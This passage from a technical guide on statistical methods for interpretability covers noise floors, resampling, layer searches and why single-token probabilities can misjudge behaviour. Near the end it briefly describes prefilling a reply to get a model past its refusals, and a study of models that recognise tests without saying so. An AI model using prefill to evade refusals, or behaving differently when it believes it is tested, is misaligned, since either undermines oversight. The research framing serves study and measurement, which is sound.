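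Later work has mostly refined this advice. KL divergence from a single reference distribution can make a component look important when the component moves the output away from both the original and the altered run. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026), a study of steering refusal, therefore tested a directional version, the KL divergence from one run minus that from the other. This version gave results similar to those from the logit difference, which the study kept as its main measure. *Weight Patching* (2026) likewise found nearly the same important heads and neurons with KL divergence as with a measure of similarity between internal vectors. When measures agree, a finding is less likely to depend on which one was used.

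The character-counting study used a different measure for each purpose. For patching, it used the logit difference and kept only prompt pairs where that difference was positive on the original prompt and more than 0.5 higher than on the altered prompt. This minimum keeps the recovery formula from dividing by a number close to zero. If the logit difference were only 0.1 higher on the original prompt, an irrelevant change of 0.1 would count as full recovery.

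The study measured suppression with the probability gap described in the previous section because the gap is easier to interpret. But a large change in the probability gap can correspond to a small change in logits. If the model's answer and the correct one both start at 0.33 and move to 0.37 and 0.29, the gap widens by 8 percentage points, about as much as the study attributed to the final MLP, while the logit difference changes by only 0.24. That is enough to change an answer when the candidates are nearly tied, but it is far from a strong signal against the correct count.

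A change in logits also has to be compared with something. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) copied a vector from a prompt that states a constraint explicitly into one that leaves it implicit. It measured the effect in nats (natural-log units), where an increase of 1 nat multiplies the odds between two answers by about 2.7. Before running the experiment, the researchers required an effect of more than 1 nat where the constraint applied and no more than 1 nat, in either direction, where they had removed it. They chose that threshold with the typical size of the gap between the two answers in mind. The gap had a standard deviation of about 3 nats, so an effect of 1 nat is about a third of a standard deviation. Whether such an effect exceeds chance depends on the number of prompts and on how much the readout varies when nothing relevant has changed.

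## Telling a meaningful change from noise

Suppose the logit lens gives "Paris" log-odds of −1.0 at layer 20 of one model and 0.5 at layer 20 of another. The difference might be due to chance in the choice of prompts or in a training run. It might be real but have a different cause from the one under study. Or it might have the expected cause but be too small to change what the model writes. An analyst has to check each possibility separately, because evidence that a change is real may not show what caused it or whether it affects the output.

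*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) contains an example of a result that is real but not specific. The researchers trained classifiers on the layers of BERT, an early language model, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Every layer did much better than guessing. They then repeated the exercise on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, and no layer of the trained model did significantly better than the random copies. The words of a review already reveal much of its sentiment, and a random network probably passes on enough of that for a classifier to use. Beating chance was therefore no evidence that training had given BERT a representation of sentiment. (The trained model's advantage did grow in the later layers, so a more sensitive test might have detected something there.)

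There doesn't appear to be a published standard threshold for a meaningful change in a readout. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) suggest a stability threshold for circuits, which are sets of connections that researchers identify as responsible for a task. The analyst draws at least 100 new samples of the prompts, finds a circuit from each, and compares the circuits in pairs. The Jaccard index of a pair is the number of connections the two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. The circuits would count as stable if the average index were above 0.8.

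They call this figure tentative, and the circuits in their own experiments averaged only 0.56. It also measures how repeatable a finding is, so we can't use it to decide how large a change in a readout must be to distinguish it from noise. For now, researchers need to measure the noise floor separately for each experiment.

### Comparisons that give a noise floor

The table lists four comparisons, ordered only roughly from weakest to strongest because they suit different experiments. Random directions apply to interventions inside one model, while repeated fine-tunes and control models apply when comparing models.

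| Comparison | What stays the same | What an effect above this floor rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrased prompts | The model and the meaning of the prompt | The effect depends on one wording |
| Random directions of equal length | The model, the prompt and the size of the intervention | Any disturbance of that size would do |
| Repeated fine-tune with another seed | The data and the training recipe | The effect is an accident of one training run |
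| Control model | The prompts and the training recipe | Any fine-tuning on those prompts would do |

Rewording the prompt is an easy way to check how much a shift depends on wording. If the shift between two models is 1.5 on the original prompt but −0.5, 0.2 and 1.8 on three rewordings, the wording matters a lot. However, some of the spread across rewordings is not noise. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found that prompts with different templates tend to activate different circuits. A noise floor based on rewordings can therefore be too high and hide a real effect.

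Comparing an intervention with random directions helps show whether it works because of its direction or only because of its size. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) used 72 altered prompts that a model got wrong. The researchers moved the model's layer-54 vector halfway back towards its value on the unaltered prompt, which raised the correct answer's margin by 2.15 and fixed 51.4% of the failures. Random vectors of the same length raised the margin by 0.01 and fixed 2.8%, and random vectors at right angles to the correction fixed 1.6%. The direction therefore mattered. But each prompt had its own correction, so the result doesn't establish that one direction would fix them all.

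A random direction is an easy control to beat, as a short calculation shows. Take a fixed direction $u$ and a random direction $r$, both of length 1, in a space of $m$ dimensions. The squares of $r$'s components along $m$ perpendicular axes add up to 1, and by symmetry they all have the same average, so

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r\cdot u)^2\big] = \frac{1}{m}.$$

With $m = 2{,}560$, the typical overlap is $1/\sqrt{2560}$, or about 2%. Almost any vector with a systematic relation to the output will have a larger overlap.

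*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) therefore adjusts the length of the random vector until it changes the model's output distribution as much, on average, as the real intervention does. Another option is to use directions that a model might plausibly produce. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) gets these by subtracting the vectors of two randomly paired inputs. If the direction under study is the difference between two vectors chosen for their meaning, this control differs from it only in meaning.

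The control should also remove as much as the intervention does. Replacing a vector $h$ with another vector $h'$ means adding $h' - h$, which removes $h$ as well as adding $h'$. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) found that directions containing $-h$ changed the model's output more, on average, than directions without it. A control that only adds a random vector would make such a replacement look special even though much of its effect comes from removing $h$.

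For fine-tuned models, the basic check is to repeat the fine-tune with a different random seed. With LoRA, the seed sets the starting values of the matrix $A$ and the order of the training data. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) did this with the same data, settings and number of steps. With 1,000 test questions, the choice of questions alone gave an uncertainty of ±3.4 percentage points. The variation between training runs was about twice as large, and the researchers concluded that they had been reporting differences too small to distinguish from noise.

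The noise floor has to be in the same units as the result, because accuracy and readouts can vary by different amounts between runs. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) uses the same estimator to measure the variation between seeds and the difference between the base and fine-tuned models, and requires the difference to exceed the variation.

One repeat may not be enough to show how much results vary between seeds. In *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), researchers trained Llama-2 on a dataset with 40% of the labels flipped, using three extra seeds. One run lost no accuracy, one lost 11%, and one collapsed. This is an extreme case, since the researchers think that so much label noise puts the model close to a tipping point.

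A formula from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* helps determine how many repeats are enough. If $B$ runs in which nothing of interest changed give values $T_1,\dots,T_B$, and the run under study gives $T$, then

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B+1}.$$

With three repeats, $\hat p$ can't fall below 1/4, however large the effect is. It takes 20 repeats to get below 0.05. Most people can't run 20 fine-tunes, so they have to rely on the effect being many times larger than the spread between a few runs, and assume that those runs are typical.

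Even a large difference between a base model and several repeated fine-tunes may be unrelated to the behaviour under study. All the runs share the same prompts, and fine-tuning on those prompts may shift the readout by itself. Only a control model can test for this, and a later section describes the results.

### Pairing and resampling by prompt

When the same prompts go through both models, it's best to subtract prompt by prompt before averaging. Some prompts give "Paris" high log-odds in any model and others give it low log-odds, and the subtraction removes much of this variation. If the log-odds have standard deviation $s$ in each model and correlation $\rho$ between the models, the differences have standard deviation

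$$s\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}.$$

With $s = 3$ and $\rho = 0.95$, the standard deviation of the per-prompt differences is 0.95. Over 100 prompts, the standard error of the mean difference is about 0.095. If each model had received its own 100 prompts, the standard error would be 0.42. A mean shift of 0.3 is more than three standard errors with pairing and less than one without it.

We use the bootstrap to estimate a 95% interval for the mean paired difference. We draw 100 prompts at random from the original 100, with replacement, so some prompts appear several times and others not at all. We compute the mean difference for this sample, repeat the process 1,000 times, and take the middle 95% of the means as the interval.

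If a prompt yields several measurements, they should stay together in the resampling. In one of their tests, Chlenski and colleagues deleted 27,516 segments of text, one at a time, from 3,270 prompts, or about 8.4 segments per prompt. Chlenski and colleagues resampled the prompts and not the segments, because segments from the same prompt are not independent. For a simple average, with $k$ measurements per prompt and a correlation of $r$ between them, treating all the measurements as independent makes the interval too narrow by a factor of

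$$\sqrt{1+(k-1)\,r}.$$

If $r$ were 0.3, the correct interval would be about 1.8 times as wide.

*Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* also keeps related cases together when computing its interval. The real correction raised the margin by 2.14 more than the random vectors did, with a 95% interval of 1.73 to 2.59.

Resampling prompts accounts only for the choice of prompts. With enough prompts, the interval around a difference between two models can become very narrow, but adding prompts does not reduce the variation between training runs. An analyst who tests one fine-tuned model on 3,000 prompts can measure that model precisely but learns very little about what the same training recipe would produce in another run.

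### Searching over layers and tokens

Many analyses look for a target token anywhere in a large set of readouts. Petrowitsch and colleagues, for example, apply the logit lens to activation differences at every layer and at several positions near the start of the text, although the method they adapted used only the middle layer. Using 24 layers and 5 positions produces 120 ranked lists, so an unrelated token has 120 chances to rank highly by accident.

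Suppose the vocabulary has 70,000 tokens and the target's rank in each list is random and independent of the other lists. The chance of reaching the top ten in one list is 10/70,000, or 1 in 7,000. The chance of reaching it in at least one of 120 lists is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{7000}\right)^{120} \approx 0.017.$$

With 12 targets there are 1,440 chances, and the probability that at least one target reaches a top ten rises to about 19%.

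The best rank is misleading too. If we place 120 points at random between 1 and 70,000, they divide the range into 121 gaps of equal average size, so the expected best rank is about 70,000/121, or 580. A report that the target "rose to rank 580 out of 70,000" therefore describes a result we would expect by chance. To have less than a 5% probability of occurring by chance, the best rank would have to be about 30 or better with one target, or 2 or better across 12 targets.

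Choosing the target after seeing the lists makes a chance match much more likely. The 120 top-ten lists contain 1,200 entries. If the analyst would consider 200 tokens in the vocabulary related to the topic, 120 random lists would contain an average of 3.4 such tokens in total, with a 97% chance of containing at least one.

Unlike the lists in this calculation, real lists are correlated, because neighbouring layers share most of their residual stream. If all 120 lists were identical, the target would have one chance in 7,000 of appearing by accident, instead of 120 such chances. Correlation bunches accidental appearances together without changing their average number. A token that appears by accident at layer 14 will probably appear at layers 13 and 15 as well, so appearances in a run of adjacent layers don't independently confirm each other.

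Second, the lists are biased because a lens can favour certain tokens on almost any input, as Belrose and colleagues found for the logit lens. A favoured token might reach the top ten in most lists, in which case 1.7% is far too low. A token that the lens disfavours might never reach it.

The formula therefore gives only a rough idea of the risk. A better estimate comes from repeating the whole search where the target shouldn't appear and recording the best rank each time. One suitable place is the difference between two fine-tunes that differ only in their seed. These searches keep the correlations and at least some of the bias of the real lists, and the recorded ranks can go into the formula for $\hat p$ above.

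Fixing the layer, position and token beforehand is simpler. In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) measured uncertainty two-thirds of the way up each of three models (layers 40, 42 and 27), to avoid picking the best layer for each model or dataset. With one list and one target, the chance of an accidental top-ten rank goes back to 1 in 7,000, at least for a token that the lens doesn't favour. An analyst who doesn't know the right layer in advance can choose it on half of the prompts and test it on the other half.

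Searching the layers for the largest effect also exaggerates its size. If five layers have the same true effect, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest of the five estimates will be 1.16 points too high on average.

*The Psychology of an AI Hacker* (2026) registered a prediction that steering a model would work best near layer 21. With three seeds, steering at layer 15 raised the score by 3.4 points, which might have suggested that layer 15 was better. With ten seeds, the gain fell to 2.3 points, hardly more than the 2.1 at layer 21, and the intervals included zero. The researchers concluded that a broad band of middle layers works about equally well.

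### Two definitions of confidence

A result can also depend on how the analyst defines the measure. In *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026) asked three chat models whether news articles from three datasets were real or fake. The models answered with the letter A or B, and the researchers varied which letter meant "real", because models tend to prefer A. They used the logit lens to read the answer and its confidence after every layer.

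Singh and colleagues defined confidence in two ways. The first is the probability of the top token in the whole vocabulary. The second is the preferred letter's share of the combined probability of A and B. Suppose that at a middle layer "the" has a probability of 0.30, A has 0.02 and B has 0.01. The first definition gives 0.30, for a token that isn't an answer, and the second gives 0.67. The second can never give less than 0.5, even if A and B both have very low probabilities. In these models the top token in the middle layers was often an ordinary word, so Singh and colleagues relied on the upper layers.

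Their main measure is the calibration error. To compute it, they sorted the answers into ten bins by confidence, took the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaged the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers. A model that is 95% confident about every article and correct on 60% of them has an error of 0.35. The table shows how much the error at the final layer changed when GPT-3.5 rewrote the articles in a different style. LUN is one of the three datasets.

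| Style of the rewritten articles | Whole-vocabulary definition | Two-letter definition |
|---|---|---|
| Sensational or emotional, LLaMA-3-8B on LUN | +0.316 | +0.345 |
| Objective or neutral, LLaMA-3-8B on LUN | −0.016 | +0.007 |
| Sensational or emotional, range over all nine model–dataset pairs | +0.216 to +0.404 | +0.21 to +0.38 |
| Objective or neutral, range over all nine model–dataset pairs | −0.026 to +0.100 | −0.03 to +0.12 |

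The definitions agree to within about 0.05 on the large effects, and under both, the ranges for the two kinds of rewriting don't overlap. But for neutral rewrites on LUN, calibration improves slightly under one definition and worsens slightly under the other. Singh and colleagues sensibly don't base any claim on the sign of this effect, because the disagreement of up to 0.05 between two reasonable definitions is a kind of noise floor, and 0.016 is well below it.

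Sensational rewriting certainly harmed the models' behaviour, reducing accuracy to between 58% and 83% of its original value. It's less clear that the damage is specific to judging whether news is true. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that sensational text might make the models worse at any task, and suggest testing this by asking the models to classify the topics of the same rewritten articles.

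They also tested four sets of articles rewritten to imitate particular publications. They did not pool the sets because all four were made from the same articles. On the smallest dataset, pooling would have treated 90 articles as 360 and made the intervals about half as wide. In all nine model–dataset pairs, the 95% interval for accuracy on the most damaging set was entirely below 50%.

Those intervals don't account for choosing the worst of four sets, which is a small version of the search problem. On the smallest dataset, Mistral-7B got 33 of 90 articles right. An exact two-sided test against 50% gives a p-value of about 0.015, and multiplying by four to correct for the choice gives about 0.06, which is borderline. On the two larger datasets, with about 1,500 articles each, accuracy is so far below 50% that the correction makes no difference.

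### Calibrating a readout against behaviour

To find out how large a change in a readout must be to affect behaviour, we can vary an intervention in steps and record the readout and the behaviour at each step. Suppose an analyst adds a direction associated with flattery to the residual stream at increasing strengths. At each strength, the analyst records the log-odds of a target token at a later layer and the share of generated replies that flatter the user. The numbers below are invented.

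| Strength | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of the target token | −6 | −5 | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 |
| Replies that flatter the user | 2% | 2% | 3% | 12% | 48% | 80% |

The readout rises steadily, but the behaviour hardly changes until the log-odds reach about −3. A shift of 1 from the starting point could be real and specific to flattery, yet make no practical difference. The same shift from −3 to −2 adds 36 percentage points. The curve therefore gives the level of the readout at which behaviour starts to change, not a minimum size for a meaningful shift.

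Braun and colleagues set the strength of each change as a fraction of the length of the vector they are changing, so that strengths can be compared across positions, layers and models.

In *CBMAS*, Ismail, Kuang and colleagues (2026) measured curves of this kind in GPT-2 Small. Their prompts offered a reassuring reply labelled A and an unsupportive one labelled B. They took the average difference between the model's vectors after choosing A and after choosing B, and added it at one layer in varying amounts. They then used the logit lens at later layers to measure the logit of A minus that of B. When they added the vector at layer 3, the logit difference at layer 6 rose with the amount added, while random and perpendicular vectors left it flat.

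The choice of readout layer made a large difference. With the vector added at layer 0, the curve was steep at layer 1 but shallow by layer 11, the last layer. An analyst who read only layer 1 would have greatly overestimated the effect on the output.

Ismail and colleagues always gave the reassuring reply the letter A, so the vector may encode the letter as much as the reassurance, and the flat controls can't rule this out. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by varying which letter names which action and scoring whichever letter names the action of interest. Ismail and colleagues also measured only the next token, so their curves show where the preferred letter changes, but not whether the model becomes more reassuring in a longer reply.

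*Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) calibrates steering strength so that simulated players in lottery and ultimatum games switch from one option to the other at a chosen point. The researchers tried a coarse grid of strengths, then repeatedly halved the range until the switching point was close enough to the target. They also recorded a linear probe's score, which moved in the intended direction.

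However, the probe read the same layer where they intervened. Adding $\lambda v$ to the stream changes a probe's score at that layer by $\lambda\,\hat w\cdot v$, where $\hat w$ is the probe's direction, whether or not later layers respond. A readout from a later layer, as in *CBMAS*, is better evidence that the model has processed the change.

Adding a probe's direction to a model's activations sometimes produces no measurable change in behaviour. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) trained a probe to recognise cases in which a model carries an error in its written reasoning through to its answer. The researchers then added the probe's direction at layer 21, at strengths from −10 to 10. The error rate stayed flat, as it did with a random direction. They tested 66 examples of each type at each strength, so the 95% interval around a rate of 50% is about 12 percentage points either way,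 which could hide a modest effect. Still, the probe's success did not predict how strongly its direction would affect behaviour.

A slope is a good summary of a curve only if the curve is close to a straight line. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises a curve by its slope only if a straight line explains at least 90% of the variance, and all five of its curves for Llama-3.1-8B met that condition. The flattery curve above would not, because a straight line explains only 78% of its variance. Its average slope of 15 percentage points per step describes neither the flat part nor the steep part.

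Positive and negative strengths can also have effects of different sizes. In *The Psychology of an AI Hacker*, a strength of +0.2 produced a gain of about 2 points at best, while −0.2 at layer 15 produced a drop of 7.1 points (interval 1.4 to 12.8) and −0.3 a drop of 11.2. Testing only positive strengths would have suggested that the direction had little effect.

A curve applies only to the intervention that produced it. In the example, 48% of replies were flattering when the log-odds of the target token were −2. Fine-tuning might raise the log-odds to the same level but also change much else in the residual stream, so the share of flattering replies could differ. Before using the curve to predict a fine-tuned model's behaviour, an analyst should generate replies from at least one fine-tuned model and check that its readout and behaviour fall near the curve.

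## Why the probability of one token can misjudge behaviour

The reliability of a calibration curve like the invented one for flattery depends on how well the target token's probability tracks the behaviour. That probability may change a great deal while the model behaves as before, or it may stay tiny at every position even though the behaviour is common.

### Several openings for one behaviour

Suppose a chat model receives a harmful request, and the analyst uses "Sorry" as the target token for refusal. In the base model, "Sorry" has a probability of 0.6 and "I", the start of "I can't help with that", has 0.3. After fine-tuning, "Sorry" has 0.1 and "I" has 0.8. The log-odds of "Sorry" have fallen by 2.6, but the model refuses as before, because the two openings have a combined probability of 0.9 in both versions.

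The model can also stop refusing while the probability of "I" stays the same, because "I" starts both "I can't help with that" and "I can help with that". In that case, the next token changes from "can't" to "can".

An obvious remedy for competing wordings is to measure a group of tokens $G$ by its total probability,

$$p(G)=\sum_{v\in G}p(v).$$

Some researchers average the logits of the group instead. This gives rare and common wordings equal weight, so the result can differ. In the refusal example, the average log-probability of "Sorry" and "I" falls by 0.41 even though their total probability hasn't changed.

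Lee and Yoshinaga (2026), in *Lightweight Hallucination Detection via Semantic Token-Group Logit Trajectories*, used averages of this kind to detect false statements. They asked models whether a statement was true and followed six words through the layers with the logit lens: "True", "Yes", "Correct", "False", "No" and "Incorrect". Each group contained one word's variants in spelling and spacing. A small classifier trained on the six curves judged statements correctly 90.7% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B. A classifier trained on the full internal vectors got 90.5%, and the model's own answers 90.0%. (The paper has not gone through peer review.)

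The affirmative words tended to gain probability in earlier layers than the negative ones, whether or not the statement was true. An analyst who followed only "True" might therefore conclude that the middle layers represented a false statement as true. Comparing the affirmative words as a group with the negative ones helps, but the analyst still has to think of all the common wordings and leave out ambiguous ones such as "I".

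The first token sometimes has little effect on whether a model's answer is correct. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) forced models to begin their solutions to school maths problems with different first tokens. For Gemma4-31B-it, a chat model, the most likely first token had a probability of 0.995, and the twentieth most likely was about three million times less probable. Yet the model solved nearly the same share of problems whichever token it started with. The base version's probabilities were less extreme, and its accuracy fell from 70% with the most likely token to 55% with the twentieth.

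*Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi et al., 2025) describes an attack called prefilling, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply. If the reply starts with "Sure! Here's the answer:", a model may comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. An analyst can use the same technique to force each common opening and read what follows, to find out how much the opening determines the rest of the reply.

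### The first token and the written answer

Multiple-choice questions should suit a one-token readout, since the answer is a single letter. Many evaluations take the letter with the highest probability at the first position of the reply and never generate any text. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) tested how often that letter matches the written answer in six instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow a user's instructions. To extract the choice from the text, the study used a fine-tuned classifier that was 99% accurate, compared with 55% for simple string matching.

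On 414 survey questions about public issues, the two methods disagreed in up to 66.2% of cases for the 7B version of Llama 2 and 13.3% for the 70B version. Some mismatches were refusals, and others came from conversational openings such as "Sure".

The prompt's format also mattered. For the 70B model, the first-token method gave C about 85% of the time when the prompt included an example ending in "Answer: C", but only 32% of the time with an instruction to start with a single letter. The written answers varied more even with the example, so the example affected the first token far more than the model's final choice.

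The table shows results on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects. The Gemma row comes from *Look at the Text*, a follow-up by Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024).

| Model | Mismatch | Accuracy of written answers | Accuracy by first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
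| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 50.8% | 30.2% |

The first-token method can also overrate a model. Llama 2 7B refused every MMLU question on moral scenarios, but the method still records an answer to each one because it compares only the probabilities of the four answer letters.

*Look at the Text* also tested how stable the answers were when the order of the options changed. For Gemma 7B, the entropy of the answers was 0.87 bits by first token and 0.56 bits by text. For a version of Mistral 7B whose first-token and text answers differed only 10% of the time, both entropies were 0.52 bits. The first token is therefore a reasonable substitute for the text when a model reliably starts with its answer, but many of these models didn't. Llama 2 began with a space, and Gemma usually began with "Answer:". Reading the second or third token instead made the results only slightly more stable.

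Cappelletti and colleagues distinguish two kinds of failure. In misalignment, the model's most likely first token isn't one of the options. In misinterpretation, the token matches an option's label but has another meaning, like the first word of "A possible answer could be C". They addressed both by prefilling the start of the reply with "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is: " and reading the next token.

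Across 14 benchmarks, prefilling raised the average accuracy of eight models by between 1.8 and 25.9 percentage points. Gemma-2-9B's accuracy on MMLU rose from 33.9% to 72.1%. Prefilling did not always help. Gemma-7B's accuracy on a test of moral decisions fell from 77.5% to 64.3%. Still, the large gains suggest that much of the problem came from reading the right quantity at the wrong position.

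Newer models can fail in the same way. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3 models a prompt that quoted a multiple-choice question, including its instruction to answer A, B, C or D, and then asked how many out of 100 readers would answer the question correctly. The permitted replies were 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. On 118 of 120 prompts, Qwen3-4B's most likely first token was a letter, because the model was about to answer the quoted question first.

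The five numbers had a median total probability of $1.4\times10^{-15}$. The scoring method divided each number's probability by the total, which made the result look like an ordinary forecast. Guo and colleagues measured its quality by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and the forecast averaged 0.49 over three Qwen3 models. Starting the reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about " raised the average to 0.62, which is still weak.

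They recommend recording the options' total first-token probability, which they call option mass. A low option mass is a reason to check a score, but it doesn't prove the score is useless. In another test, they asked models whether their own answers were true. "True" and "False" had a median combined probability of at most $5.1\times10^{-8}$ on trivia questions, yet their ratio predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.86.

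Tokenization can make the probability of one token misleading even at the right position. An answer letter may have one token with a preceding space and another without, and *Mind the Gap* (2025) compares the two ways of reading it. If several options share a first token, their combined probability may be high, but the readout can't distinguish between them.

### Only the leading token counts

Under greedy decoding, the model always writes the most probable token. If "No" has probability 0.55 and "Yes" has 0.45, "Yes" can fall to 0.01 without changing the reply. But if "Yes" rises from 0.49 to 0.51 and "No" falls from 0.51 to 0.49, the reply changes. The size of a shift in a token's probability matters less here than the gap between that token and its most probable alternative.

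With more than two options, the target's probability alone doesn't determine whether it is the most likely option. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a correct option with a probability of 0.4. The model is right if the remaining 0.6 is spread evenly over three wrong options, but wrong if it all goes to one of them.

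The study tested how this affects predictions across five families of models and twelve benchmarks. For each question, it measured the correlation between models' scores and the computing power used to train them. On a set of science questions, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. Dividing the correct answer's probability by the total for all the options reduced that share to 40%, and using accuracy reduced it further.

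The wrong options cause the deterioration. Their probabilities also tend to rise with training compute, and for a given probability of the correct answer they can differ by orders of magnitude. Averaging over questions doesn't cancel these differences, because moving probability between two wrong options affects accuracy only where one of them has a probability close to or above the correct answer's. An analyst who expects a fine-tuned model to answer differently should therefore record the most probable alternative to the target on each prompt.

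Unlike greedy decoding, sampling draws each token in proportion to its probability, so any change in probability changes how often the token appears. However, a single sampled reply can easily disagree with the most probable token. If that token has a probability of 0.55, a single draw picks a different one 45% of the time. *Agree to Disagree?* (2025), a study of how models misgender people, derives a minimum rate for this kind of disagreement between probability-based and generation-based evaluations.

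### Answers longer than one token

Suppose a model gives "New" a probability of 0.5 and "London" 0.4. After "New", it gives "York" 0.55 and "Delhi" 0.45. "London" is the most probable complete answer, because "New York" has a probability of 0.275, but greedy decoding produces "New York". If fine-tuning swaps the probabilities of "York" and "Delhi", the greedy answer changes to "New Delhi", but a readout of the first token shows no difference.

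To score a complete answer $w_1,\dots,w_n$ after a prompt $x$, we can add up the log-probabilities of its tokens:

$$\ln p(w_1,\dots,w_n\mid x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p(w_i\mid x,w_1,\dots,w_{i-1}).$$

Adding up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in an answer distinguishes "New York" from "New Delhi" but favours short answers. A ten-token answer with a probability of 0.8 at every step has a total probability of 0.107, less than a one-token answer at 0.2. Dividing the sum by the number of tokens reverses the order. Scoring whole answers also splits the probability among more wordings than scoring one token does, because a refusal has a few common openings but thousands of possible complete sentences.

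In *My Answer is C*, Wang and colleagues tested only the first token and called for similar checks of whole-sequence scores. Scoring more tokens doesn't help, though, if the model is about to write something else. In the forecasting experiment, Guo and colleagues scored each permitted number by its full sequence, but the forecasts were no better than chance until the team corrected the position.

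Inside the model, the J-lens also shows only pieces of concepts that span several tokens. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) gives a prompt that describes a black hole and leads to the answer "event horizon". At layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B, the J-lens ranks "black" eighth, but this token could be the start of "black hole" or "black coffee".

Their method, Concept Lens, has two stages:

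- It takes first tokens from the J-lens ranking and asks the model to complete each into a phrase that fits the prompt.
- It runs each phrase through a fixed, unrelated prompt, averages the resulting vectors after subtracting the usual background, and compares the phrase's direction with the original activation.

The second-stage score doesn't depend on how likely the model was to write the phrase, so a fluent phrase gets no advantage.

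Gong and colleagues tested the method on 2,400 sentences with a known intermediate concept, using five models. It ranked the right phrase in the top ten in 36.6% of cases when built on the J-lens and 54.5% when built on the R-lens. An older method, which compares the activation with a prepared list of concepts, succeeded in 21.7% of cases. When the researchers added the right phrase to the candidates, the success rate rose to between 80% and 99%. Most failures therefore occurred because the method never proposed the phrase, so a phrase's absence from the list is weak evidence that the model isn't representing it. Some matches may also be accidental, because a phrase counted as a success if it ranked in the top ten at just one layer in a chosen band.

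Even a good readout of a phrase may not predict a model's reply. In one example, a model received two versions of a puzzle, one of which contained a contradiction. It answered "Noor is the youngest" both times, although Concept Lens showed "contradiction between the statements" for the inconsistent version. The model had apparently detected the problem but didn't mention it.

### Reasoning before the answer

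Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. The token at the start of the reply then belongs to the reasoning, and the probability of the final answer $a$ depends on everything the model might write first:

$$P(a)=\sum_r P(r)\,P(a\mid r),$$

where $r$ is a possible piece of reasoning. Suppose there are only two. The first occurs 60% of the time and leads to "Yes" with a probability of 0.9. The second occurs 40% of the time and leads to "Yes" with a probability of 0.1. Overall, the model answers "Yes" 58% of the time.

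Fine-tuning might make the first line of reasoning half as common and change nothing else. The rate of "Yes" would then fall to 34%. An analyst who supplies fixed reasoning and reads the probability of "Yes" after it would find the same value in both models, either 0.9 or 0.1 depending on the reasoning, and would conclude that nothing had changed. To measure the effect, the analyst has to let each model write its own reasoning, usually many times.

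### Behaviours without a word of their own

No single token means that a reply is flattering or deceptive. Awareness of being tested is even harder to measure this way, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Researchers usually look for this awareness in the model's written reasoning, so when they find less of it, they can't tell whether the model notices fewer tests or only mentions them less.

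In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) made a model that leaves a visible mark when it recognises a test. (A model organism is a model trained to have a property that researchers want to study.) The team trained Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 invented documents about a company whose models add the section sign, §, to an answer whenever they believe they are being tested. Further training removed most mentions of tests from the written reasoning but kept the sign in the answer.

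How often the sign appears depends strongly on what the model is told. On MMLU, it appeared in 99.7% of answers, but in only 0.1% when the model was told that this was not a test. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, it rose from 5.0% to 94.3% when the model was told that this was a test. In simulated office tasks, however, it appeared in under 1% of replies even when the model was told this.

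Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the sign before it appeared, using the model's activations. They built 22 readouts from groups of words in the J-lens. The most successful took the log of the total probability of words such as "evaluation", "benchmark" and "graded", and subtracted the same quantity for words such as "deployment", "customer" and "real". Another used a much shorter list from Gurnee and colleagues, with "fictional" and "simulation". They averaged each readout over layers 24 to 58, which they had fixed in advance.

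The table gives the AUC at the last token before the reply begins, where the readouts generally worked best. It also includes the best linear probe and an activation oracle, a copy of the model trained to answer questions about activations. WildChat contains real conversations, and BBH contains reasoning problems. The other two sets contain prompts with hints of a test.

| Prompts | Long word lists | "Fictional", "simulation" | Best probe | Activation oracle |
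|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.821 | 0.676 | 0.794 | 0.562 |
| BBH | 0.777 | 0.542 | 0.850 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.657 | 0.519 | 0.512 | 0.702 |
| Triggers | 0.516 | 0.446 | 0.527 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.717 | 0.531 | 0.661 | 0.632 |

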